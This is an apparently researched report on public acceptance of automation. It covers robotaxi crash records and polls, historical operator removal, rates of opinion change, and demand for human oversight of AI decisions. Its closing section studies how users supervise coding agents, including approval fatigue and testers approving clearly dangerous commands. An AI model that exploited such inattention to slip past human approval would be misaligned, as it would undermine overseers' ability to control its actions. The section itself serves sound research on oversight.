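Both comparisons have other limits. About half the Waymo cars in the institute's 64 crashes were empty, so there were fewer people to injure. No one died in those crashes, but 50 million miles is too few to say much about deaths, because human drivers in these areas were involved in only about one fatal crash per 45 million miles. The cars also drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped (Quartz, 2026). Other robotaxi companies don't publish their mileage, so nobody can calculate comparable rates for them.

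The human averages also include drunk and distracted drivers, so a passenger who expects a sober, attentive taxi driver may want a stricter comparison. Still, studies using different methods have found that Waymo's cars crash less often than the average driver in the cities where they operate.

### Opinion and the safety record

Waymo's driverless mileage grew more than fivefold between the end of 2024 and June 2026, but national opinion hardly changed, as J.D. Power's flat confidence index shows. Ten weeks after the institute published its results, Minneapolis's council voted to require a person in every robotaxi, though its members were also worried about jobs, a concern unrelated to crash rates.

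So a good safety record has not been enough to persuade people who live far from the cars. But many of them have probably never seen the figures, since uneventful journeys rarely make the news. The national surveys are therefore a weak test of whether knowing the record would persuade people.

San Francisco fits the safety explanation better. Waymo's crash rate there was about 10% below human drivers' in 2023 and 31% below in 2024, so its record improved while support rose. But the 2023 rate comes from only about six crashes, and few voters can have noticed the difference. They are more likely to have noticed Cruise, whose driverless cars had 41 crashes across all cities by Teoh and colleagues' count, compared with about 17 for Waymo's before 2024.

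An experiment could settle the question by showing the real crash record to half of a random sample. Good trials of this kind seem scarce. *Anticipated emotions associated with trust in autonomous vehicles* (2022) comes fairly close. It gave participants either favourable or unfavourable information about self-driving cars and measured their trust. But the favourable information was mostly about the cars' potential to remove human error, not their actual record. The unfavourable group also watched a video of a car failing to handle a situation, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the facts.

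The unfavourable facts included a claim that self-driving cars had 0.36 injuries per crash, compared with 0.25 for ordinary cars. These figures don't account for how often each kind of car crashes. If self-driving cars avoided most minor collisions, they could have more injuries per crash and still hurt fewer people.

The way companies present the record may matter too. Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, reports that Waymo had never before expressed its results as a number of crashes avoided. To test this, researchers could show one group "82% fewer", another "841 fewer" and a third neither figure, then ask all three a month later whether they would ride, since people asked straight away may repeat what they have just read.

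### After Uber, Cruise and the blackout

The clearest jump in fear came after an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian, in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. In AAA polls, the share of drivers who would be afraid to ride in a self-driving car rose from 63% in December 2017 to 73% in April 2018. The April poll had more than 1,000 respondents, and if the December poll was about as large, chance would rarely produce a ten-point rise. *Consumer Trust in Self-Driving Car Technology Has Made a Sudden U-Turn* (Korosec, 2018) reports that fear among millennials rose from 49% to 64%, the largest increase of any generation.

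Most of the increase remained about a year later, in early 2019, when 71% were afraid. It is unclear how long it lasted after that, because AAA's later polls recorded far more people as unsure.

However, the crash may only have reversed a brief improvement. In early 2017, before anyone had died in such a crash, 78% were afraid and 19% said they would trust the car. In April 2018, a few weeks after Herzberg's death, 20% said they would trust it, so Americans were no warier than they had been a year earlier.

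In October 2023, another vehicle knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco, and the robotaxi dragged her. National polls show little sign that this crash reduced public confidence, although Teoh and colleagues write that both it and the Uber crash did. AAA's and YouGov's polls both found slightly less fear or worry in 2024 than before the Cruise crash. Opinion could have dipped and recovered between polls.

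A reaction in San Francisco would be even easier to miss. GrowSF polled voters just before the collision and did not poll them again until July 2025, when support was far higher. Any local loss of confidence had ended within those 21 months, but it might have lasted three weeks or a year and a half.

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, more than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled, at least 63 of them needed someone to retrieve them, and one delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes. The price-comparison company Obi put Waymo's local fleet at roughly 1,000 around that time, so the count of stalled cars may include some more than once.

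No poll asked San Franciscans the same question shortly before and after the blackout. The Chronicle's poll five months later found no obvious loss of support, and people kept riding. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that growth in Waymo's California rides slowed in early 2026, but rides reached a record of about 1.53 million in September, 50% more than a year earlier. These figures cover the whole state and depend partly on how many cars Waymo has, so some San Franciscans could still have stopped riding.

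The Uber crash had the largest measured effect on opinion, and it happened when almost nobody had ridden in a driverless car. That fits the theory that accidents hurt opinion of a technology more when it is unfamiliar. But the crash was also the only one of the three incidents to kill someone, which may be the simpler explanation.

Both crashes had a more obvious effect on the companies. Uber stopped testing in four cities, and Cruise's driverless service ended. Safety may therefore affect demand indirectly. A bad crash can take the cars off the road before people get used to them, and a good record lets a company expand so more people can ride.

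### Fares and waiting times

Automotive World reports that in Obi's 2025 price comparison in San Francisco, Waymo's robotaxi rides cost on average 41% more than Lyft's and 31% more than Uber's, and had the longest waits. Even so, 70% of people who had used Waymo preferred it to Uber and Lyft. Convenience, if it means low prices and short waits, cannot explain why they chose Waymo.

According to Obi (2026), the fare difference had narrowed to between 12% and 27% by the end of 2025 because Waymo had cut its fares and Uber and Lyft had raised theirs. The median fares below are from the San Francisco Bay Area. The last column adds a 15% tip for human drivers.

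| Service | Person in the car | Median fare | With tip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | None | $17.25 | $17.25 |
| Uber | Driver | $14.94 | $17.18 |
| Lyft | Driver | $12.99 | $14.94 |
| Tesla | Safety driver | $7.39 | – |

A typical Waymo ride now costs about the same as an Uber ride with a 15% tip. Many passengers tip less or nothing, so Waymo still costs them more.

Tesla offers an automated car with a person on board for less than half of Waymo's fare, but its passengers wait longer. Axios' *Tesla's robotaxis win on price, lose on wait times* (2026) reports that Tesla had only about 156 cars in the area, and Sherwood News' *Tesla's robotaxi is way cheaper than Uber, Lyft, or Waymo* adds that long waits quickly cancel out the appeal of a low fare. Until the waits are similar, the two companies' passenger numbers can't show what riders think of the safety driver.

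Waymo's higher fares don't show that most people prefer it, because a company with a small fleet needs only enough enthusiasts to fill its cars. In Obi's 2025 survey, fewer than half of respondents (42.7%) said they would pay extra, up to $10. Riders also tend to have higher incomes, so a premium that seems small to them might put others off.

Novelty probably explains some of the early demand. Ashwini Anburajan of Obi, quoted in Futurism's *Waymo Money*, attributed riders' willingness to pay to both excitement about the technology and "a real preference to sometimes be in the car without a driver". If novelty were the main attraction, people would try a robotaxi once or twice and go back to cheaper rides.

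Waymo evidently expects some riders to keep riding. In June 2026 it announced an invitation-only membership for its most frequent riders, with priority pickups and 10% credit on rides (Waymo, 2026). Membership costs $29.99 a month (Popa, 2026). Someone who joined only for the credit would need to spend about $300 a month, or 17 rides at the median fare, to break even. A member who rides less than that is presumably paying for shorter waits. The number of people who have joined would be better evidence than the offer.

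Some robotaxi rides probably replace rides with drivers. *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers* (Tidmarsh, 2026) reports that ride-hailing drivers in Los Angeles have worked and earned less overall since Waymo arrived. Other changes in the city could have contributed, so a comparison with similar cities that have no robotaxis would help show how much of the decline is due to Waymo.

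Waymo's ridership in California also seems to respond to service quality. Waymo stopped using freeways for more than two months in 2026, which made some trips slower, and resumed at the end of July. Hubbard calculates that weekly rides fell from about 315,000 in June to 288,000 in July and August, then rose to 357,000 in September. For July to September, Waymo reported its lowest rate of collisions per mile in seven quarters.

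Rides fell while the safety record was improving and rose once the cars could use freeways again. Convenience explains this pattern better than safety does, but riders did not have the collision figures at the time, and the freeway pause may have worried some of them. Summer travel and the growth of the fleet could also have affected the number of rides.

Low fares gave people in Wuhan a reason to ride that San Francisco's early users did not have. Many of the travellers Cai and Wang surveyed there also rated the cars well for comfort and performance. About 83% of respondents were in their twenties or thirties, so the survey provides little evidence about older people.

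### The appeal of having no driver

The absence of a driver can itself attract riders. Sacra's investor report *Waymo vs. Tesla vs. Baidu* describes Waymo as selling a private and predictable ride, since a human driver may cancel, take a wrong turn, expect a tip or make small talk. This fits J.D. Power's finding that most robotaxi riders would choose a robotaxi for a private conversation. These passengers would pay to avoid a human driver.

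Passengers can prefer to ride alone without having changed their minds about safety. Some may have disliked sharing a car with a stranger for years but had no alternative until robotaxis arrived. If so, they never wanted a driver, and robotaxis revealed this preference rather than changing it.

Robotaxis are still less popular with women than with men, despite the privacy they offer. In the University of Texas survey by the TBD National Center, 10.2% of men and 4.1% of women had ridden in one. Obi found that 57% of men and 47% of women would trust a robotaxi to pick up a child. Some women feel safer from harassment without a driver, but other concerns evidently matter too.

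### The reasons supporters give

GrowSF asked 539 of the San Francisco voters who supported robotaxis in July 2025 to explain why in their own words.

| Reason | Share of supporters |
|---|---|
| Safer than human driving | 30% |
| Dependable or efficient | 18% |
| Safer than ride-shares | 16% |
| The way of the future | 12% |
| Convenient or available | 9% |

Safety comes out well ahead of convenience. However, "safer than ride-shares" could mean fewer crashes or no risk from the driver, and "dependable" is close to what many people mean by convenient.

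These answers are weak evidence of what changed voters' minds, because most supporters may never have changed theirs. Support was already 44% in 2023, and if everyone in that group stayed in favour, they made up about two thirds of the 67% in 2025. They may sincerely call robotaxis safe, but their answers do not explain the 23-point rise.

People are also poor at identifying the causes of their own choices. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who chose between identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers tended to pick the pair furthest to the right, but said they chose it for its quality, and none mentioned its position. A voter who has got used to robotaxis might likewise say that safety changed their mind, because it sounds like a better reason than familiarity.

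Questions about a particular trip may work better. The interview guide for *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026) includes questions about how often users take robotaxis and cars with drivers, in what situations they choose each, and what the traffic and weather were like. The answers still depend on memory, but they concern a real choice. To study changes of opinion, pollsters would need to survey the same voters again and compare the reasons given by those who had switched with the reasons given by those who had always been in favour.

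### Owners' savings

Metro owners can save a lot of money by removing drivers. Cohen and colleagues estimated in 2015 that unattended lines need 30% to 70% fewer staff, though how much owners save on wages also depends on whether the remaining staff earn more. The range is wide probably because metros differ in how many former drivers they move to stations.

The timing fits this explanation well. Owners of metros and office buildings removed operators when new lines or equipment made the saving possible, whatever the public thought at the time. The 1945 strike fits less well because it came several years too early.

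Owners seldom let passengers choose between a human operator and automation. Line 1 in Paris ran trains with and without drivers for some months, but only because the line was converted gradually. Metros and office buildings also did not normally charge less for the automated version, so users had no chance to decide whether an operator was worth the money.

In most cities, robotaxi passengers can still call a car with a driver, so their choice is some evidence of what they prefer. Savings can explain why companies want to remove drivers, but not why passengers choose robotaxis, and Waymo's fares show that passengers have not always shared in those savings. Passengers' choices will be weaker evidence if ride-hailing drivers quit, because longer waits for a human driver would push people towards robotaxis regardless of preference.

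### Different causes in different cases

No single explanation fits every case. For each case, the table lists the explanation that best fits the timing, the strongest alternative, and the evidence that would most help decide between the two.

| Case | Best fit | Main rival | Useful evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office elevators in the 1950s | Owners' savings, once the equipment worked | Habit, from apartment elevators | Tenants' opinions before and after automation |
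| Driverless metros | Owners' savings and the need for more trains | Habit | How many passengers would wait for a staffed train |
| San Francisco robotaxis, opinion | Living with the cars, along with Cruise's departure | Waymo's safety record | Repeat interviews with the same voters |
| San Francisco robotaxis, early use | Privacy and a better ride | Novelty | How often the first riders still use them |
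| Wuhan robotaxis, use | Low fares | Novelty | Use after fares rise |
| US national opinion | Little lasting change to explain | – | A trial using the real crash record |

The judgement about San Francisco opinion is the least certain, because so much changed between the two polls. Cities where Waymo has been the only robotaxi company and has had a good record from the start would be a better test, because Cruise's departure could not explain a rise in support there.

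## How fast demand has faded: estimates from the dated cases

Opposition to robotaxis in San Francisco fell from 51% to 29% in 22 months, an average of one point a month. The yearly change in log-odds is a better measure of how fast opinion changes than points per month, because projecting it forward keeps the share between 0% and 100%. If opposition kept falling by a point a month, it would reach zero in December 2027 and then turn negative.

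### Measuring change in log-odds

The log-odds of a share p is ln(p/(1 − p)), the natural logarithm of the share of people who hold a view divided by the share who don't. It is 0 at 50%, about 2.2 at 90% and about −2.2 at 10%. A ten-point fall changes the log-odds by −0.41 if it starts at 50%, where it means winning over a fifth of the objectors, and by −1.21 if it starts at 15%, where it means winning over two thirds of them.

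Which group's fear seems to have fallen most can depend on the scale used. *A Majority of U.S. Drivers Still Don't Trust Self-Driving Cars* (Korosec, 2018) reports that during 2017 the share afraid to ride fell from 73% to 49% among millennials and from 85% to 68% among baby boomers. The drop was larger among millennials in percentage points (24 against 17), but the log-odds fell by about 1.0 in both groups.

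A steady yearly change in log-odds produces the S-shaped curve of diffusion theory, and the r in that formula is the size of the change. But opinion may not follow this curve, especially after an accident.

### San Francisco

In San Francisco the log-odds of opposition fell from 0.04 to −0.90 over 1.83 years. That is about 0.51 a year, which means that the odds of a voter being opposed fell by 40% a year. If that continued, opposition would reach 10% about 4.4 years after the first poll, in early 2028. The log-odds of strong opposition fell at a similar rate, 0.57 a year.

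The first poll was fairly small, with 458 interviews and a margin of error of 4.9 points (GrowSF, *September 2023 Poll Results*, 2023). Allowing for sampling error in both polls, the rate could be between about −0.37 and −0.65 a year, and opposition would reach 10% between early 2027 and early 2029.

Timing affects the estimate about as much as sampling does. If opposition was normally 45% and the trouble with Cruise's cars temporarily raised it, the underlying rate was −0.38.

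There is also some evidence that the fall has stopped. In the Chronicle's poll of May 2026, 30% of the voters who took a side opposed driverless cars, the same as in July 2025. At the earlier rate of decline, the share would have been about 22%. The May 2026 and July 2025 polls asked different questions, though, so this evidence is weak. GrowSF's *July 2026 Poll Results* (2026) include no question about driverless cars, so the rate of decline is estimated from two polls.

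### The AAA polls

Estimates from the national polls by AAA, the American motoring organisation, vary widely depending on the starting date. Each rate below is measured from the date shown to January 2025, when 61% of drivers were afraid to ride in a self-driving car.

| Starting poll | Afraid at the start | Yearly change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2017 | 78% | −0.10 |
| December 2017 | 63% | −0.01 |
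| January 2021 | 54% | +0.07 |
| 2022 | 55% | +0.08 |
| January 2023 | 68% | −0.15 |

If fear changed at −0.10 a year, it would fall to 10% in about 2051. At −0.01 a year, the fall would take more than two centuries, and at +0.08 fear would rise instead.

The two rates that start in 2017 do not validly measure change. Puma notes in *Fear of Self-Driving Cars on the Rise* that AAA changed its method and that its results from before 2021 are not comparable with later ones. Excluding people who were unsure removes one effect of the new method and changes the −0.10 to about +0.02.

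According to Engram's *Would You Get in a Self-Driving Car?*, 54% of respondents were afraid and 32% were unsure in 2021, when the comparable polls begin. The share who were afraid rose by seven points over the next four years. Each poll has a margin of error of about four points, so this rise is only just larger than chance would normally produce. The same is true of the seven-point fall since 2023.

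AAA's early polls also show how wrong a forecast from a short trend can be. Fear fell from 78% to 63% in roughly 11 months of 2017, a rate of about −0.8 a year, which is faster than San Francisco's. Projecting that rate forward would have given about 13% of drivers afraid in January 2021. The new polling method may explain some of the gap between that and the measured 54%, but surely not most of it. Fear had already risen back to 73% by spring 2018.

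Subtracting GrowSF's rate from AAA's, or the reverse, would not give the effect of living with robotaxis, because the two polls measure different things. AAA asks drivers whether they would be afraid to ride, and GrowSF asks voters whether the city should allow the service. Someone can be too nervous to ride and still see no reason to stop other people. Answers differ by question even within one AAA poll. Puma's *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists* reports that 61% of drivers said they were afraid, while 53% would not choose to ride in a robotaxi.

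YouGov's national question about allowing driverless taxis in the respondent's own town is closer to GrowSF's. Opposition rose from 56% in September 2023 to 58% two years later, a rate of +0.04 a year. Adding the May 2026 poll, which found 51% opposed, reverses the direction and makes the rate −0.08. *More Americans are open to robotaxis, but many still have concerns* (Broderick, 2026) suggests that opinion may have kept softening since early 2025, so an estimate that ends then could already be out of date.

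### From the first machine to the last operator

Historical cases cover much longer periods, but they have few usable opinion polls. Instead, they provide lags, the number of years between one stage of automation and the next. In the table, "common use" means roughly that more than half of the service runs without an operator.

| Case | First public use without an operator | Common use | End of operator requirements |
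|---|---|---|---|
| Elevators | 1890s in small buildings, about 1950 in busy offices | By 1963 in New York, judging by jobs | Censored: some rail stations had attendants in 2022 |
| Telephones | 1892 at a small company, 1919 at AT&T | By 1940 on AT&T's network | 1978, when AT&T replaced its last manual switchboards |
| Metros | 1981 | Censored at 45 years | Censored at 45 years |
| Robotaxis | 2020 | Censored at 6 years | Censored at 6 years |

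The lag for elevators is about 65 years counting from the first push-button elevators in small buildings, or about 13 counting from the first that could serve a busy office. A lag counted from before the machine could do the job includes the time spent on engineering as well as the time public demand took to fade.

The end of a lag is also hard to date. New York's elevator operators fell from 35,000 in 1950 to 10,000 in 1963, or about 9% a year. In the news story that Realtime1960s reprints, the union's president, Thomas Shortman, predicted that the elevator man would be "a thing of the past" in the city within a decade. A steady 9% decline would have left nearly 4,000 operators in 1973. The last few per cent of the jobs went much more slowly than the first 70%, and landlords were still asking permission to replace operators in the 1990s.

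Statisticians call a case censored when they know it has lasted at least a certain time but not when it will end. In medical trials, for example, some patients are still alive when the trial finishes. Dropping them would make the disease look deadlier than it is, because only the people who died would count. Likewise, dropping metros and robotaxis from the table would make demand for operators seem to fade faster than it does.

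Operator requirements with known dates show how large the error can be. The labour agreement that kept firemen on diesel locomotives lasted 26 years, from 1937 to 1963, and Oregon's general ban on self-service petrol lasted 72, an average of 49 years. But three other requirements are still in force. New Jersey's ban on self-service petrol has lasted 77 years so far, the American two-pilot rule about 61, and the federal rule on freight crews two.

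If every requirement has the same chance of ending each year, the usual estimate of the average lifetime is the total years in force divided by the number of endings. That is 238 divided by 2, or 119 years, more than twice the figure from the finished cases alone. With only two endings, the estimate is very rough, and a 95% confidence interval runs from about 33 years to nearly 1,000. The assumption of a constant chance is also doubtful, because Oregon's ban became easier to end once the state had made exceptions.

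### Famous successes and new services

People often cite elevators in arguments about robotaxis. In Mass Transit's *New poll shows what San Francisco residents really think about Waymo cars*, the consultant Brad Templeton says people used to be very scared of elevators, and he expects anxiety about self-driving cars to fade in the same way. He may be right, but people remember the elevator operator because the job vanished. Among 271 occupations in the 1950 census, Bessen found only one that had disappeared this way. Most of the other 270 had no machine ready to replace them, so one in 271 is far too low an estimate of the odds that robotaxis will follow the same path, but it suggests that the elevator is unusual.

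A fairer sample would include every job that had an automatic substitute on sale in, say, 1950, whatever happened to the job afterward. It would include airline pilots, who had autopilots by then and are still in the cockpit.

Polls can have the same problem. GrowSF left the question about driverless cars out of the results it posted in October 2023, then included the 2023 answers beside the 2025 ones in a later announcement. A group that favours robotaxis has more reason to publicise a rise in support than a fall. The shift in San Francisco is too large to dismiss on those grounds, but polls that found no change may have gone unpublished.

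Most driverless metro lines opened without drivers, so many of the successes also didn't involve removing a driver. The length of unattended track grew about elevenfold between 2000 and 2023, but this is little evidence that passengers on older lines stopped wanting drivers.

Removing an operator from an existing system usually takes longer and costs more than building a new system without one. Paris opened its first unattended line 14 years before it finished converting Line 1, and London has not converted any of its Underground lines. Automatic elevators cost little extra in a new office building, whereas the Empire State Building had to replace equipment that already worked.

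Robotaxis are somewhere in between. They are a new service, and in most cities a passenger who wants a driver can still call one. People may object less to gaining an option than to losing one, so San Francisco's rate could overstate how quickly demand for drivers would fade if they disappeared altogether.

### Comparison with other changes

In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied 15 technologies in 166 countries and found that countries adopted them an average of 45 years after their invention. Newer technologies spread faster. The average includes technologies that replaced no visible person. It also measures adoption from a point long before most people use a technology, so it is more comparable to the first column of the lag table than to the later ones. Even so, it suggests that a transition of several decades is ordinary.

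Opinion in San Francisco changed at least five times as fast as American opinion on interracial and same-sex marriage, two well-known cases of large change. In Gallup's polls, approval of marriage between Black and white people rose from 4% in 1958 to 94% in 2021, or about 0.09 a year in log-odds. Support for same-sex marriage rose from 27% in 1996 to 71% in 2023, or 0.07 a year.

This is most likely because the San Francisco figure covers less than two years. Over a short period, a temporary swing can account for most of the measured rate, as it did in AAA's polls in 2017, but over several decades such swings mostly cancel out. The marriage series are also famous successes, so a typical opinion probably changes more slowly than either.

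### A range with conditions

If people in a city see the machines every day, the machines work well and nobody dies in a prominent crash, the log-odds of opposition could plausibly fall by 0.1 to 0.5 a year. The upper figure is San Francisco's. The lower figure is close to the long-run rates for marriage, and allows for the possibility that Cruise's departure caused much of the change in San Francisco. At these rates, opposition would take about 4 to 22 years to fall from 50% to 10%.

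Kothari's comparison of places with and without Waymo gives a rate inside that range. In Waymo's areas, 52% wanted robotaxis to be legal, compared with 34% elsewhere, a gap of 0.74 in log-odds. If opinion in those areas had started out like the rest of the country's, and residents had lived with the cars for two years on average, it would have moved by 0.37 a year. Both assumptions are guesses, and if the areas were friendlier to robotaxis from the start, the true rate is lower.

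Where few people have ridden in a driverless vehicle, as in the United States as a whole, national polls are consistent with anything from a fall of about 0.1 a year in the log-odds of opposition to a rise of about 0.1. At the fastest rate of decline in that range, opposition would take 22 years to fall from 50% to 10%.

These ranges describe opposition to driverless vehicles, but people may want human help for longer. In YouGov's polls, the share of Americans who saw the lack of human assistance as a disadvantage of driverless taxis hardly changed between March 2025 and May 2026. The ranges also don't show when an operator requirement will end. Oregon, for example, kept its general ban on self-service petrol for 41 years after the 1982 vote.

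## Public demand for human oversight of AI decisions

In Switzerland, the share of people who wanted certain decisions left entirely to humans rose from 18% to 26% between early 2022 and mid-2023. ChatGPT came out in between, so demand for human decision-makers grew while AI became much more familiar. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (Baumann, Urman and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,514 adults before the launch and 1,488 after. The questions covered seven decisions: spotting fake news, pricing liability insurance, granting a loan, diagnosing an illness, choosing whom to interview for a job, ending a patient's treatment and releasing a prisoner.

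### Four levels of control

For each decision, respondents chose the arrangement they thought best. The figures below are averages across the seven decisions, and the remaining 1% to 2% of answers were "I don't know".

| Level of control | Who does what | Early 2022 | Mid-2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human only | A person decides without any AI | 18.0% | 25.5% |
| Human decision with AI assistance | The AI advises and a person decides | 42.1% | 40.6% |
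| AI decision with human oversight | The AI decides, and a person always checks and steps in if necessary | 30.0% | 26.1% |
| AI only | The AI decides by itself | 7.9% | 6.7% |

About 90% of answers in 2022 and 92% in 2023 included a human role, so demand for some human involvement had little room to grow. The main change was that more people wanted no AI at all, and fewer wanted AI to decide with a person checking. Support for human-only decisions rose by about 0.3 log-odds a year, a little over half the rate at which opposition to robotaxis fell in San Francisco.

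In a separate question, respondents rated how acceptable it would be for an AI system to make each decision. The share of "not acceptable at all" answers rose from just under 24% to 30%. Answers depended heavily on the stakes. In mid-2023, about 40% wanted only humans involved in decisions such as releasing a prisoner or ending treatment, well above the average for all seven decisions.

These surveys cannot show that ChatGPT caused the change, although the timing makes it an obvious candidate. Each survey sampled different people. Weighting made both samples match the Swiss population on age, gender, language, education and politics, but they could still have differed in other ways, such as how much people trusted large companies. Even perfectly matched samples would not provide a comparison group, because everyone in Switzerland lived through the same 18 months. The surveys therefore cannot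 show how opinion would have changed without ChatGPT.

Many respondents may also have been reacting to news about AI rather than to their own experience with it. By mid-2023, 96% had heard of ChatGPT, but only 45% had tried it and 15% used it regularly. Baumann and colleagues suggest that reports of chatbots' errors and biases made people more sceptical. That would fit the experiments on algorithm aversion. A better test would follow the same people over time and compare those who took up ChatGPT with those who did not, but it would still be imperfect because people choose whether to use it.

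With only two waves, the study also leaves open whether the rise continued after 2023.

### American surveys up to 2026

Pollsters in the United States have repeated general questions about AI more often than questions about oversight. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. Data ending in 2025 would have suggested that concern was fading.

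Gallup also asked in 2023 and 2026 whether AI performs various tasks better or worse than people. The share who thought AI was worse fell by seven points for driving, six for financial advice and five for medical advice, but hardly changed for hiring recommendations. If people want a human mainly because they think AI is less able, their demand for one should weaken in driving and medicine before hiring.

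Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports a July 2026 survey of 5,154 adults about decisions on hiring, loans, parole, college places and who gets a medical procedure first. Fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision unsupervised, and 45% to 54%, depending on the decision, wanted no AI involved at all. These figures don't establish a trend without earlier answers to the same questions. But 72% of adults had used a major AI tool by the time of the survey, up from 50% in late 2024, so demand for a human was still widespread after most people had tried AI.

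People object less to AI that helps a human decide than to AI that decides alone. In the Rutgers survey, 34% would let it assist with hiring decisions without making the final call, and 26% would let it assist with parole decisions. In the Pew Research Center's *Americans’ views on use of AI in hiring* (2023), a large majority opposed letting AI make the final hiring decision, but views on letting it review applications were more mixed. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025), a review of 251 studies, reports that in other fields, too, people tend to support AI that adds to human ability and to be more sceptical when it seems to replace human judgement.

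### What job applicants value

Surveys like these show that people want a human involved, but not how much they care or why. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2026) examined both questions with 1,919 American job seekers. Each person saw eight pairs of imaginary hiring systems and chose the one in each pair they would rather be judged by.

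The systems differed in who made the decision, what share of qualified applicants they wrongly rejected (10%, 20% or 30%), and which of four protections they offered. A computer set each feature randomly and independently, so on average, systems with an appeal were as accurate and as likely to have a human in charge as systems without one. If people chose systems with an appeal more often, the appeal itself must have been the reason.

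| Change to the hiring system | Increase in the chance of being chosen |
|---|---|
| A human decides after suggestions from the AI, instead of the AI alone | 28.7 points |
| A human decides among applicants who pass the AI's screening, instead of the AI alone | 25.7 points |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | 28.5 points |
| Applicants can appeal to a human after a rejection | 15.6 points |
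| Applicants can ask for a human evaluation from the start | 12.9 points |
| Applicants get a meaningful explanation | 12.8 points |
| An independent body audits the system for bias | 6.8 points |

Applicants valued having a human decide about as much as preventing the wrongful rejection of one in five qualified people. They valued the audit much less, perhaps because a rejected applicant cannot use it to have their application reconsidered.

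In the second row, the AI screens first and can reject an application before any human sees it, so the human cannot correct a mistaken rejection. Surprisingly, applicants still valued this human about 90% as much as one who decided on every application. Some may not have thought through the difference, which the on-screen text described in a few words. Either way, the result further suggests that nominal oversight could satisfy much of the public demand for a human.

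Wang and colleagues then tested whether people valued these protections only because they correct errors. If so, an appeal should be worth much more in a system that wrongly rejects 30% of qualified applicants than in one that rejects 10%, because three times as many people would need it. Before examining the data, the researchers decided to treat a change of less than five points across that range as negligible.

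The values of the appeal, the audit and the option of a human from the start all stayed within that limit, and the value of the appeal would have stayed within even a three-point limit. The advantage of a human decider did not grow with the error rate either. It was 28.5 points at the lowest error rate, 28.9 at the middle one and 23.9 at the highest, though the drop at the highest rate was not significant in a different statistical model.

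This is evidence that applicants value procedure partly for its own sake, for example because a hearing from another person feels respectful. But there are other explanations. Applicants may doubt that an appeal would work at an employer whose system makes so many mistakes, which would offset their greater need for one. They may also take the offer of an appeal as a sign that the system makes fewer errors than stated. Even the most accurate system wrongly rejected one in ten, so the experiment does not show whether people would want a human if errors almost disappeared.

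Greater accuracy can make up for the lack of a human. On average, applicants would be about as likely to choose an AI that decided alone with a wrongful rejection rate of 10% as a system that included a human and had a rate of 30%. So applicants might choose a more accurate AI even if they wanted a human to decide just as much as before.

The choices were hypothetical, and the protections required no time or effort from applicants. Applicants also couldn't reject both systems, though in real life many would have little choice anyway. Their intention to apply to employers that use AI in hiring averaged 3.24 on a five-point scale, while their belief that such hiring is legitimate averaged 2.85. A steady flow of applications would therefore be weak evidence that applicants accept the system, just as a full metro train is weak evidence that passengers don't want staff.

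### How users supervise coding agents

People who use AI for their own work often choose to give up some control. The best data come from coding agents, AI systems that write software and run commands on the user's computer. Many of these agents need the user's approval before each action unless the user turns this off.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people who had used the company's AI agent, Claude Code, for fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. Among people with 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. The data cover only users who had signed up since 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by the time of the report in February had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing to delegate from the start.

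Experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with about 5% for new users. A turn is a stretch of work between the user's messages. Anthropic interprets the increase as a change in how users oversee the agent. Someone who approves each action can refuse a bad one and rarely needs to interrupt, while someone who lets the agent run has to watch for trouble. The Decoder, a technology news site, puts more weight on how small the increase is.

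Interruptions are also an imperfect measure of supervision. Users supplied missing information or corrections in 32% of them. In another 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user had enough help to continue alone. Among Anthropic staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. People may intervene less often because the agent needs less correction, or because they have stopped watching it.

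Having a person approve every action may provide little supervision. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission requests. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so that figure alone does not prove carelessness. But Anthropic paid for a study in which 1,053 professional testers each received one request to run a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% refused. The refusal rate was about 17% when the request came early in a session and 5% when it came after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than most users.

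Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this loss of attention approval fatigue. Gomes and McPeak, writing for the rival company Cursor, also say people stop reading carefully after enough requests. Both companies benefit if customers let agents run longer, but researchers outside them have reached similar conclusions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that some users switch off approvals to avoid hundreds of requests in a session. Convenience explains that choice better than a belief that the agent is safe.

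*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved some kinds of action without a close look, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference that could easily be chance. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to often approve actions this way (70%) than those who knew of none (43%). The gap remained after the researchers allowed for how long and how often people had used agents.

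Many developers still supervised the agent. In the same survey, 57% said they watched its output and intervened when necessary, and 65% wanted it to check with them before changing critical or security-sensitive code. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They found that people switch between setting limits in advance, watching the agent work and reviewing the result afterwards, depending on the risk, their trust in the agent and how much time they have.

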